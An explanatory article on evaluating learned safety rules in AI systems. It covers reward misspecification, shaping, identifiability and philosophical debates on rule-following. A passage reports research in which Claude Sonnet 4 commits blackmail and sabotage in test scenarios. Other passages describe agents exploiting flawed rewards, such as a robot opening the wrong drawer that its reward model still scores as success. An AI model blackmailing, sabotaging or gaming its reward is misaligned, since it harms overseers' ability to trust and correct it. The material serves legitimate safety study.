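# Judging a learned safety rule by its content or by the behavior it produces

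## What a learned safety rule is and the two ways to judge it

A learned safety rule is a restriction on behavior that an AI system acquires from data, rather than one a programmer writes out. The data may be demonstrations of safe conduct, people's choices between two recorded attempts at a task, or examples of good answers. Developers use learning because many restrictions are hard to write out. For example, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a car merging onto a highway should keep a safe distance from its neighbors, but the right distance depends on the weather, the speed and the traffic.

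Such data usually fit more than one rule, so a system may behave exactly as its designers wanted in training and in every test and still have learned a rule they did not intend. An evaluator can judge the rule by its content or by the behavior it produces, and the two judgments sometimes differ.

### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car and of the cars around it. An *action* is something the system can do next, such as braking. A *policy* is the mapping from states to actions that the system follows, and part of one might be "brake when the car ahead is closer than 20 meters." The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Ice on the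 road changes these probabilities because the same pressure on the brake slows the car less.

A *reward function* scores each step, and the *return* is the total score over a run. Later steps usually count for less, which is called *discounting*. Each step of delay multiplies the score by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

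*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 4. *Regret* is the return lost, as measured by the intended reward, when a system optimizes a different reward. If the returns above come from the intended reward, and training on a faulty reward produces this policy, the regret is 10 − 4 = 6, because always driving safely would return 10.

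A reward function also contains more than a ranking of outcomes. These numbers rank the safe trip above the parked car and the parked car above the crash. But they also rank a trip with a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked, because its expected reward is 4 and the parked car's is 0. A designer who disagrees with that has the wrong reward function, even though it ranks the three outcomes correctly.

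A *constraint* marks states or actions as forbidden regardless of the reward. A hard constraint permits no violations, while a soft one allows them in some runs as long as the average violation across runs stays under a limit. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations seen in training and those encountered later, as when a self-driving car trained in a dry city first drives in snow. The later situations are called out-of-distribution.

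### Three forms of learned rule

The first form is a reward function learned from people's preferences or demonstrations. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human preferences between pairs of outputs and assume that these preferences reflect an unknown true reward. They fit a reward model to the preferences, then train the language model to score well under it, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The fitting typically relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when the first output's reward is higher by 1.

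Learning from demonstrations works backward from an expert's behavior to a reward that would make that behavior optimal. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem ill-posed because several distinct rewards may explain the same behavior. Algorithms commonly add a mathematical condition to select one of these rewards, but the condition adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

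A learned rule can also be a constraint inferred from safe demonstrations. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a grid on which an agent seeks the shortest path to a goal. The agent first plans a direct route. The expert went around a region that this route crosses, so the algorithm marks that region as forbidden and the agent plans again. This repeats until the agent's path imitates the expert's. These algorithms generally assume the reward is known, because different combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same demonstrations. Even with a known reward, an expert may have avoided a region for reasons unrelated to safety, and a learned constraint can forbid the wrong states.

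In both cases, an evaluator can query or plot a separate function, or compare it with another. The third form, a disposition trained into a language model, has no separate function because the rule exists only in the network's weights, mixed with everything else the model learned.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. When asked what it would cook with, the model left out all five for 4% of dishes before training and about 90% afterwards. Agarwal also asked what a professional chef would use in the traditional dish. The untrained model named at least one of the five for 93% of dishes. That fell to 36% after training on corrected recipes and to 14% after training with a reward for leaving the ingredients out. The intended rule was about the model's own cooking,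 but the reward-trained model had learned something closer to a ban on the ingredients' names in any context, as expected from a reward that penalized the names in any context. When told to list what they avoid, the trained models named fewer than 0.2 of the five ingredients on average, so Agarwal could not recover the rule by asking for it.

The dispositions that AI companies train are much broader than this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from committing blackmail, sabotage and similar acts in fictional scenarios that made them tempting. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training so close to the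 test can lower the measured rate without improving the model's results on audits held out from training. Anthropic's work on "model spec midtraining", which trains a model on documents about its intended principles before showing it examples, is based on the hypothesis that demonstrations don't fully specify how the model should generalize.

Even the intended rule for such a model may have no exact statement. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and acknowledges that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

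### The two criteria

Under the *behavioral criterion*, a learned rule is good if the system that has it acts as intended. For a reward function, an evaluator can make this exact by training a policy to maximize the learned reward R̂ and measuring its return under the intended reward R. The learned reward is good if the policy's regret, the gap between its return and the best achievable return under R, is at or near zero. Regret depends on where the system starts and on the transition dynamics, so a behavioral judgment always applies to some range of situations, which the evaluator should state.

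Under the *content criterion*, a learned rule is good if it matches the intended rule. A learned constraint should forbid the same states as the intended constraint. A learned reward should rank possible outcomes, and gambles between them, in the same order as the intended reward, including outcomes the system has never had to choose between.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show how the criteria part with an example of three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C. The agent learns that A is best, then C, then B. As long as A is within reach the agent goes to A, which is what the user wants, and nothing in its behavior betrays the mistake. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. By the behavioral criterion, over situations in which A is reachable, the learned rule is flawless.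 By the content criterion it was wrong from the start, and a direct comparison of the two rankings would have found the reversed pair before anyone deployed the agent. (Gleave and colleagues turned such comparisons into a numerical distance, EPIC.)

The example has only three states, so a careful tester could have thought to remove A. In a realistic environment, the tester has to guess which of a vast number of changes will matter.

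Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar mismatch in a trained network. They trained the network to predict reward in a small maze, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block, and its outputs closely matched the true rewards. By checking which pixels affected the output and then feeding in hand-made images, they worked out that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 otherwise. In the original maze, the agent covers the block when it reaches it, so this rule matches the true reward. When they deleted the block from the image, the network output a reward near 1 even though the agent hadn't reached the goal.

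The next result supports judging the learned reward by the behavior it produces. Michaud and colleagues built a second maze with two goal blocks, where the learned reward gave badly wrong values, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. An evaluator who rejected the network for its content would have rejected something that worked in both mazes. They had to imagine a third maze, with an object that destroys the goal blocks, to describe a case where the learned reward would make an agent behave badly.

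The content criterion can also err, by rejecting a correct rule that appears in an unfamiliar form. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) compares this to two sentences with the same meaning, and gives eating out less and cooking at home more as an example of goals that nearly match. Gleave and colleagues give a stricter example, in which two reward functions for a small grid, Sparse and Dense, look quite different but always have the same optimal policies. Anyone who compares rules by content must therefore first decide which differences to ignore.

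### Testing by rollout

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one recorded run of a policy. This method can make a good reward look bad or a bad reward look good.

The simplest cause of a false positive, in which a wrong reward passes, is a test environment that never separates the wrong reward from the right one. The A, B, C example is one case, and the same paper gives another with two rewards for a grid with a cliff. On a firm floor, both rewards favor the same route. If the floor is slippery, so that the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction, the optimal policy for one of them takes a lower-reward path away from the edge. A tester who used only the firm floor would conclude that the rewards were equivalent. As Gleave and colleagues note, any black-box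 test of a reward is informative only about the transitions that occur during testing.

The result of a behavioral test also depends on which policy is tested. Many methods train an agent alongside the reward, and researchers have tended to report how well that agent does. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In a simulated running task, giving the first agent more training between rounds of feedback improved its performance but made the new agents do worse. A simpler task with two rooms suggests why. The first agent spent its time in the rewarded room, so the feedback hardly covered the other room, where the learned reward had erroneously high values that could attract a new agent. Averaging five separately trained reward networks removed the problem in that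 task. Gleave and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern in another maze. A policy trained alongside its reward had a return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 achieved with the true reward, while a new policy trained on the same learned reward had a return of only −27.3.

A recent robotics study shows that a wrong reward can pass the usual checks when the tester records too little. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images against an instruction. Practitioners usually check that such a model separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises in training. Robometer passed both checks. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record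 of task completion raised success by 13.9 points with no clear rise in wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, Robometer training also raised success, but wrong-drawer failures increased from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

Most of the untrained robot's attempts got almost nowhere and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above them, so training replaced these weak attempts with openings of both the right and the wrong drawer. This is arguably a weaker objection to judging a rule by the behavior it produces than the others, since anyone who watched which drawer opened would have caught the fault. It does show a problem with reducing behavior to a success rate.

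A rollout can produce a false negative, in which a correct reward fails, because it tests the reward and the training algorithm together. Michaud and colleagues observe that when the policy does badly, the tester often cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the algorithm failed to optimize it. Sparse rewards are a well-known cause of this problem. A reward given only at the goal may be correct, but an agent that never reaches the goal by chance has nothing to learn from.

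Razin and colleagues showed that the problem persists in language models. They proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a language model is likely to produce, training is slow however accurately the reward model ranks them. Their lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. To test this, they used a high-quality reward model as the "true" reward, in place of human judgment, and shrank the gaps between its scores without changing the ranking. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model improved more slowly on this perfectly accurate reward than on learned rewards that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own outputs correctly. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward even raised the true reward more than training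 on the original true reward did. With longer training, models trained on the learned rewards stopped improving sooner and their true reward could start to fall, so a tester who stopped early would have preferred the wrong rule.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since each verdict requires a full training run. It encourages designers to adjust a reward until one algorithm produces the intended behavior in one environment, which Muslimani and colleagues describe as overfitting the reward to that setup.

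## What it means to follow one rule rather than another

An evaluator who suspects that a well-behaved system has the wrong rule assumes that which rule the system has depends on more than its outputs. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about this assumption for decades, mostly with examples from grammar and arithmetic.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one based on the old Latin grammarians and the other a streamlined modern system. The grammars are *extensionally equivalent*, meaning they generate exactly the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys from both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, because both describe it truly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned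 it. A rule that guides behavior is a cause of it, and Quine uses "guides" only for people who know the rule and can state it.

By this standard, no grammar guides native speakers. They conform to the rules of English much as a falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted an intermediate case, in which speakers have a grammar in mind but can't state it. One of two equivalent grammars could then be right and the other wrong.

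Quine worried about what evidence could show that a speaker follows one grammar rather than another. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Speakers accept the sentence either way, so their acceptance can't decide between the two. Asking them which division is real doesn't help either, because the linguist has no test for what the question means. Quine left open the possibility of an answer, but he asked that any claim that a speaker is implicitly guided by a rule connect to some further observable disposition, such as which inferences or rearrangements of a sentence the speaker will accept.

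A rule in a neural network's weights falls in this middle ground. Agarwal's models left out the forbidden ingredients but couldn't list them, so by Quine's strict standard no rule guided them. That standard seems too narrow for machines, since training clearly caused the behavior. Quine's request for further evidence is more useful. Anyone who says a model has one rule rather than an equivalent one should be able to say what else would differ.

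One proposal is that which rule someone follows depends on what causes their behavior. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, traces to Gareth Evans the view that a speaker's tacit rules are dispositions and that a correct theory has to match the causal structure of the physical states behind them. Evans used a toy language of a hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. A speaker could memorize a hundred meanings, or learn twenty words and how to combine them, and would understand every sentence either way. But a speaker who had learned the words and then forgot one name would lose ten sentences at once, while one who had memorized the sentences could lose just one.

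### Kripke's quus

Quine had two rules that agree everywhere. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke considered rules that agree only on the cases so far, and raised a deeper doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his example. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, a function with its own symbol:

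x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If the person meant quus, the right answer is 5. Every sum they have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The skeptic grants that the person's memory is perfect and will accept any fact about their behavior or mind as evidence. The challenge is to name the fact that makes it true that they meant addition.

The skeptic's doubt also applies if the person learned a general method rather than a list of sums. Suppose the method for adding x and y is to count out x marbles and y marbles, push the heaps together and count the result. The skeptic can say that by "count" the person may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting on every heap the person has counted so far. Any further rule for how to apply the previous one is open to the same doubt.

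The *dispositional* answer appeals to what the person would say, whether or not anyone ever asks. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Similarly, on this view, someone who would say 125 when asked for 68 + 57 means addition rather than the original quus. For a learned safety rule, the equivalent is what the system would do on every possible input, including those outside the training data.

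Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. People die, and some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. The skeptic can therefore define a new function, *skaddition*, which matches addition when the numbers are small enough for the person to have a disposition to add them, and otherwise gives 5. A defender may say that the person would still give the sum if they had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke replies that nobody knows what such a person would do, and that they might go insane. The defender could stipulate that the person carries out their intention to add, but that assumes the fact in dispute.

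His other main objection is that if people's dispositions determine which function they mean, they can't make systematic mistakes. On that view, someone disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7 is correctly computing some other function, though we would naturally say that they mean addition and keep getting it wrong. Kripke thought the underlying problem was that a disposition determines only what someone will say, while a rule determines what they ought to say. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning involves an "ought" of this kind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). Kripke also denied that a machine could supply the missing fact by embodying addition in its operations.

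The solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact that makes someone mean addition rather than some other rule. Instead, people are entitled to say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This resembles the behavioral criterion, and it has the same difficulty of deciding which cases, and how many, are enough.

These objections matter less for safety evaluation than for theories of meaning. The designers decide what the system ought to do, so an output can be wrong by their rule whatever rule the system has. Skaddition differs from addition only on sums the person has no disposition to answer, and a safety rule that likewise failed only on inputs the system could never process would do no harm. Quus is more worrying because it differs from addition on a sum that someone could ask for tomorrow.

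A system that has the right rule but applies it badly may need a different repair from one that has the wrong rule, and the outputs alone may not show which problem it has. Kripke's doubt that any fact determines which rule someone is following also applies to the designers, since there may be no fact about what they intended for a case they never considered.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

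The vision scientist David Marr offered a more exact way to say what two systems share. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) uses a supermarket cash register to describe three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. The most abstract level covers the *function* the machine computes and why that function suits the task. A cash register adds, and Marr derives this from shoppers' expectations that buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price.

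These four conditions do not uniquely define addition, though Marr says it is a theorem that they do. The cube root of x³ + y³ also satisfies them, and a register that used it would charge about $1.26 for two items at $1 each. So even a written rule can permit a function that nobody wanted.

The middle level covers the *algorithm*, the steps that turn input into output, and the way the machine represents its inputs and outputs. A cash register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost pair first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The lowest level is the physical *implementation*. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the register in a different physical form. Marr also describes a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

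The levels constrain each other only loosely, so knowing the function leaves a wide choice of algorithms. But Marr notes that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when they reach their limits or lack critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms that compute the same function for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the second and doesn't use the first. Quine had asked for this kind of further evidence.

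In *Rules and Representations* (1988), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn draws a similar distinction. He calls two systems *weakly equivalent* if they have the same input-output behavior. *Strong equivalence* also requires the same algorithm and data structures, and therefore the same basic operations. He replies to Quine that a claim can be true or false before anyone knows how to test it. Two theories may agree on all available evidence and still make different claims about what happens inside a system.

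Response times are one source of evidence. Suppose two theories predict equally well how long people take to do a task. One calculates the time from an equation, and the other derives it from the number of steps the mind goes through. Pylyshyn expects psychologists to prefer the second theory because it explains why the task takes that long.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects that psychologists can't use processing times or people's reports to choose between rival models of the mind unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. If that is right, they can't identify the algorithm the mind uses without studying the brain. Researchers who study an artificial network have an advantage because they can record and alter every value inside it, but they still have to work out which values correspond to steps in a rule.

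### Three meanings of "different rule"

Saying that a system learned a different rule can mean any of three things. The system may compute a *different function*, producing a different output for at least one input. It may use a *different algorithm*, reaching the same outputs by different steps. Or it may have a *different implementation*, carrying out the same steps in a different physical form.

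A hypothetical warehouse vehicle should keep moving only if it could still stop before the nearest obstacle. It travels at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 meters per second, and its sensor reports the gap ahead as a whole number of meters from 1 to 20, so there are 100 possible inputs. The brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second, so its stopping distance at speed v is v²/4 meters. One controller calculates this distance and lets the vehicle continue only if the gap is larger. Another looks up the answer in a table of 100 entries and permits movement if it finds no entry. Both forbid the same 13 combinations of speed and gap and permit the other 87.

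The two controllers compute the same function on every input that can occur, but they use different algorithms: one looks up the answer in a table and the other calculates it. No test of the vehicle's stop-or-go decisions could show which one the vehicle uses. Moving the table from one memory chip to another would change only the implementation.

Now suppose the owner fits a faster motor, and the vehicle approaches an obstacle 8 meters away at 6 meters per second. It needs 9 meters to stop. The calculating controller forbids movement, but the table has no entry for that speed, so a vehicle using the table continues and hits the obstacle. The two controllers now differ in function as well as algorithm because the range of possible inputs has grown.

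The general procedure isn't always safer than the table. If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, every stopping distance doubles and 26 combinations become dangerous. Both controllers still forbid only 13 of them, because both depend on the old braking figure. The general procedure is easier to correct, though, because an engineer only has to change one number. Correcting the table takes 13 new entries, and missing one could cause a collision.

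### Which differences matter to an evaluator

A safety evaluator has the most direct reason to care about a different function, because harm comes from what a system does. That concern covers every input that could occur, including the many that no tester will try. The new motor shows why the evaluator should also ask how the range of possible inputs might change after deployment.

A difference in algorithm matters less directly. If two systems agree on every input they could ever receive, neither can make a harmful decision that the other wouldn't make. But evaluators can seldom check every input, and knowing the algorithm helps them judge the ones they haven't checked. Suppose a tester has tried 99 of the vehicle's 100 combinations and found no error. Those results are strong evidence about the last combination if the controller calculates a stopping distance, but little evidence if it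 uses a table, because someone may have mistyped the untested entry.

Networks can also produce the same outputs throughout training and diverge later, which is a practical reason to look for differences in their algorithms before their outputs differ.

Ordinary operation may not show whether a system has a rule at all. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn describes a box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse regularly comes before a single one, except after a particular longer pattern, when the order reverses. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where a double pulse is *i*, a single pulse is *e* and the longer pattern is *c*, so the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". An observer who didn't know this might take it for a feature of the circuitry. If the box sends German words instead, the regularity disappears, even though the wiring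 is the same.

A safety record can mislead in the same way. A delivery robot might never have crossed a pedestrian walkway because all its deliveries have been on one side. Its behavior fits a rule against crossing, but no such rule guides it, and the first delivery to the other side would reveal this. Pylyshyn's method is to change the information a system works with, but not its physical structure, and see whether the pattern of behavior persists.

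A different implementation usually matters least. Swapping two neurons in a network's hidden layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. An evaluator who counted this as a new rule would reject a harmless copy. Physical details matter when they affect the output. Pylyshyn mentions a calculator whose last digit is sometimes off by 1 because of rounding. At 4 meters per second the warehouse vehicle needs exactly 4 meters to stop, so with a gap of 4 meters it shouldn't continue. A chip that rounded the stopping distance to 3.9999 would let it continue. Computing speed matters too, because a correct decision is useless if it comes after a collision.

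Whether two rules count as the same function also depends on what the evaluator includes in the system. In the A, B, C example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent with the learned ranking and one with the intended ranking map situations to actions in the same way as long as A stays reachable, even though their reward functions differ. An evaluator who reports that two rules are "the same" therefore needs to say whether the comparison covered whole agents or only their reward functions.

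## Degrees of behavioral equivalence

To judge whether two reward functions produce the same behavior, an evaluator has to decide which behavior to compare and in which situations. The loosest standard requires only the same actions in the tested states. A stricter one requires the same optimal policies throughout one environment, and a stricter one still requires the same ranking of all policies there. The widest standard requires the same optimal policies under any transition dynamics and from any starting state.

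### Agreement within one environment

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot, and a run ends when it reaches the customer. Driving straight there earns a reward of 4. Going by way of a charger earns 0 for the first leg and 5 for the second. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the charger route returns 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than 4, so the best policy goes by the charger.

Suppose a learned reward also gives 1 for every step the robot waits at the charger. The robot still heads for the charger, so a tester who watched only its first move would notice no difference. But waiting there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, more than the 5 for finishing the delivery, so the robot stays at the charger and never delivers the parcel.

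Two rewards with the same optimal policies agree on the best actions in every state, but they can disagree about all the others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if one can choose a value ψ(s) for each state s such that, for every action a,

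E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states the action may lead to. The reward for a suboptimal action can therefore fall without limit, or rise until it almost ties with the best.

This freedom matters because training often fails to reach the best policy. Suppose a third route crosses a playground and is worth −50 under the intended reward and 4.4 under the learned one. The charger route is best under both, but a robot that takes the second-best route drives straight to the customer under the intended reward and across the playground under the learned one.

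Requiring the same ordering of all policies rules this out. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions order all policies in an environment the same way if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, potential shaping (explained below), and *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward.

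Redistribution is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a car that brakes hard stops safely 90% of the time and skids 10% of the time, and either result ends the run. The intended reward is 1 for a stop and −9 for a skid, which averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. A learned reward of −1 for a stop and 9 for a skid also averages 0. If braking gently earns −2 under both rewards, both favor hard braking and rank every policy the same. On an icier road, where half of all hard stops end in a skid, hard braking averages −4 under the intended reward and 4 under the learned one. Gentle braking still earns −2, so the car should now brake gently, but a car trained on the learned reward would keep braking hard.

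### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a change that is harmless under any dynamics. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The system gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over n steps, the additions come to

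[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last term also vanishes, because γⁿ shrinks toward zero in a long run, and in a run that ends, the designer has to give the final state a potential of 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank. This holds for any dynamics because the sum doesn't depend on transition probabilities.

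In the robot example, let the potential be 2 at the depot, 10 at the charger and 0 at the customer.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| Depot to charger | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Charger to customer | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −5 |

The direct route now returns 2, and the charger route returns 7 + 0.9 × (−5) = 2.5. Both returns are lower by 2, which is the depot's potential, so the charger route is still better by 0.5. Yet the new reward function looks very different, with a large positive reward for reaching the charger and a penalty for delivering the parcel. Anyone comparing rewards by content has to remove shaping first, as EPIC does.

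A bonus that isn't potential shaping can change the best policy. Suppose the robot can also drive back from the charger to the depot for a reward of 0, and the designer adds 2 to the original reward each time it arrives at the charger. Going back and forth forever then returns 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5, which is more than the 6.5 from delivering the parcel after one visit. To prevent this in the case without discounting, the additions around any cycle must sum to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Potential shaping does this by subtracting the bonus when the robot leaves the charger.

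Even adding the same constant to every step's reward is safe only if runs never end, in which case it amounts to shaping with an equal potential in every state. In the robot example, subtracting 1 from every step lowers the direct route's return to 3 and the charger route's to 2.6. This reverses their order, because the charger route is longer and the deduction applies to it twice.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any addition other than potential shaping changes the optimal policies for some reward and some dynamics. Gleave and colleagues note that the old and new sets of optimal policies then share no policy.

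Two rewards can have the same optimal policies in every environment and still rank other policies differently. Suppose one reward gives a heater 2 per step for its low setting, 0.5 for medium and 0 for high, whatever the state, and another gives 2, 1.5 and 0. Low is best under both in any environment. But flipping a coin between low and high averages 1 under both, so medium is worse than the coin flip under the first reward and better under the second. No combination of shaping and scaling turns one of these rewards into the other. Rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive factor have the same optimal policies and also rank all other policies the same way.

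### What different data can pin down

A learned reward is inferred from data, so its possible errors depend on which rewards the data can distinguish. Skalse and colleagues worked this out for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data of each kind.

| Data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfectly optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits; rewards elsewhere are almost free |
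| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping, redistribution, and rewards for transitions that no run can reach |
| The exact return of every full run | Shaping in which every starting state has a potential of 0, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy choices between full runs | Shaping in which all starting states have the same potential, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
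| Noisy choices between fragments of runs | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

The noisy choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the error rate shows how large the difference in reward is. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order of the outcomes. In the earlier driving example, a trip with a one-in-ten chance of a crash was still better than staying parked. If a crash were worth −500 instead of −50, the order of the three outcomes wouldn't change, but the risky trip would average −41. Perfect choices between single outcomes would be the same under both rewards.

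The kind of data also matters in the skidding car example. Demonstrations of hard braking fit both rewards equally well, no matter how many the expert provides. Asking a person to choose between a recording of a safe stop and one of a skid would soon show which reward was right.

These are best cases, because they assume the algorithm has the right model of how people choose and act. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider this assumption unrealistic outside very narrow domains, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology.

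If the environment stays the same, every kind of data in the table is enough to find an optimal policy. If the dynamics change, demonstrations may no longer be enough. On the icy road, a learned reward can give hard braking an average of any number L and keep the old average of 0 by assigning −L/4 to a stop and 9L/4 to a skid. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if redistribution leaves the data unchanged, the learned reward can have any average in the new environment for every state and action whose dynamics have changed.

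The proof requires a reward that depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states. But shaping, which was harmless when the reward could depend on the next state, then becomes a problem when the dynamics change.

### Constraints and regularization

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards of this simpler kind, learned from experts who obey safety constraints. They model the expert as maximizing reward minus a *regularization* term, which discourages some policies and usually ensures that only one is optimal. The common choice is entropy regularization, which favors randomness. An entropy-regularized expert takes every action at least occasionally and better actions more often, so its action frequencies determine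 the reward up to potential shaping.

This result does not hold when the expert is constrained. In one of their examples, an expert in a single state chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. With entropy regularization, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time. If a safety constraint caps that rate at 75%, the expert takes the action 75% of the time. Under the cap, any difference in reward of about 1.1 or more, even 200, would produce the same behavior. An algorithm that ignored the cap would infer a difference of 1.1 and predict 75% even after the cap is gone.

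Other types of regularization cause the same problem even without a constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the entropy term with half the sum of the squared probabilities. The expert then takes the better action every time, as it would for any difference in reward of 1 or more. Once the expert has stopped taking an action, lowering that action's reward further doesn't change the expert's behavior. Entropy regularization avoids this because it never lets a probability reach zero. The problem is serious for a safety rule, because an expert who never does something dangerous gives no evidence of how bad it would be.

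Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then proved that, under entropy or similar regularization, a learned reward carries over to all nearby dynamics and all constraint limits only if the data determine the reward up to a constant. This seems to contradict the result that shaping is harmless under any dynamics.

Shaping depends on the state the system enters, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action can include only the average potential of the next state under the training dynamics. In the shaped robot example, heading for the charger earns 7 because the robot arrives at a state with a potential of 10. If someone locks the door to the charger, the robot stays at the depot when it tries to leave. A reward that depends on the next state gives this attempt 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. A reward attached to the action still gives 7, so the robot drives at the locked door forever, for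 a return of 70. Under the original reward, it would have gone straight to the customer.

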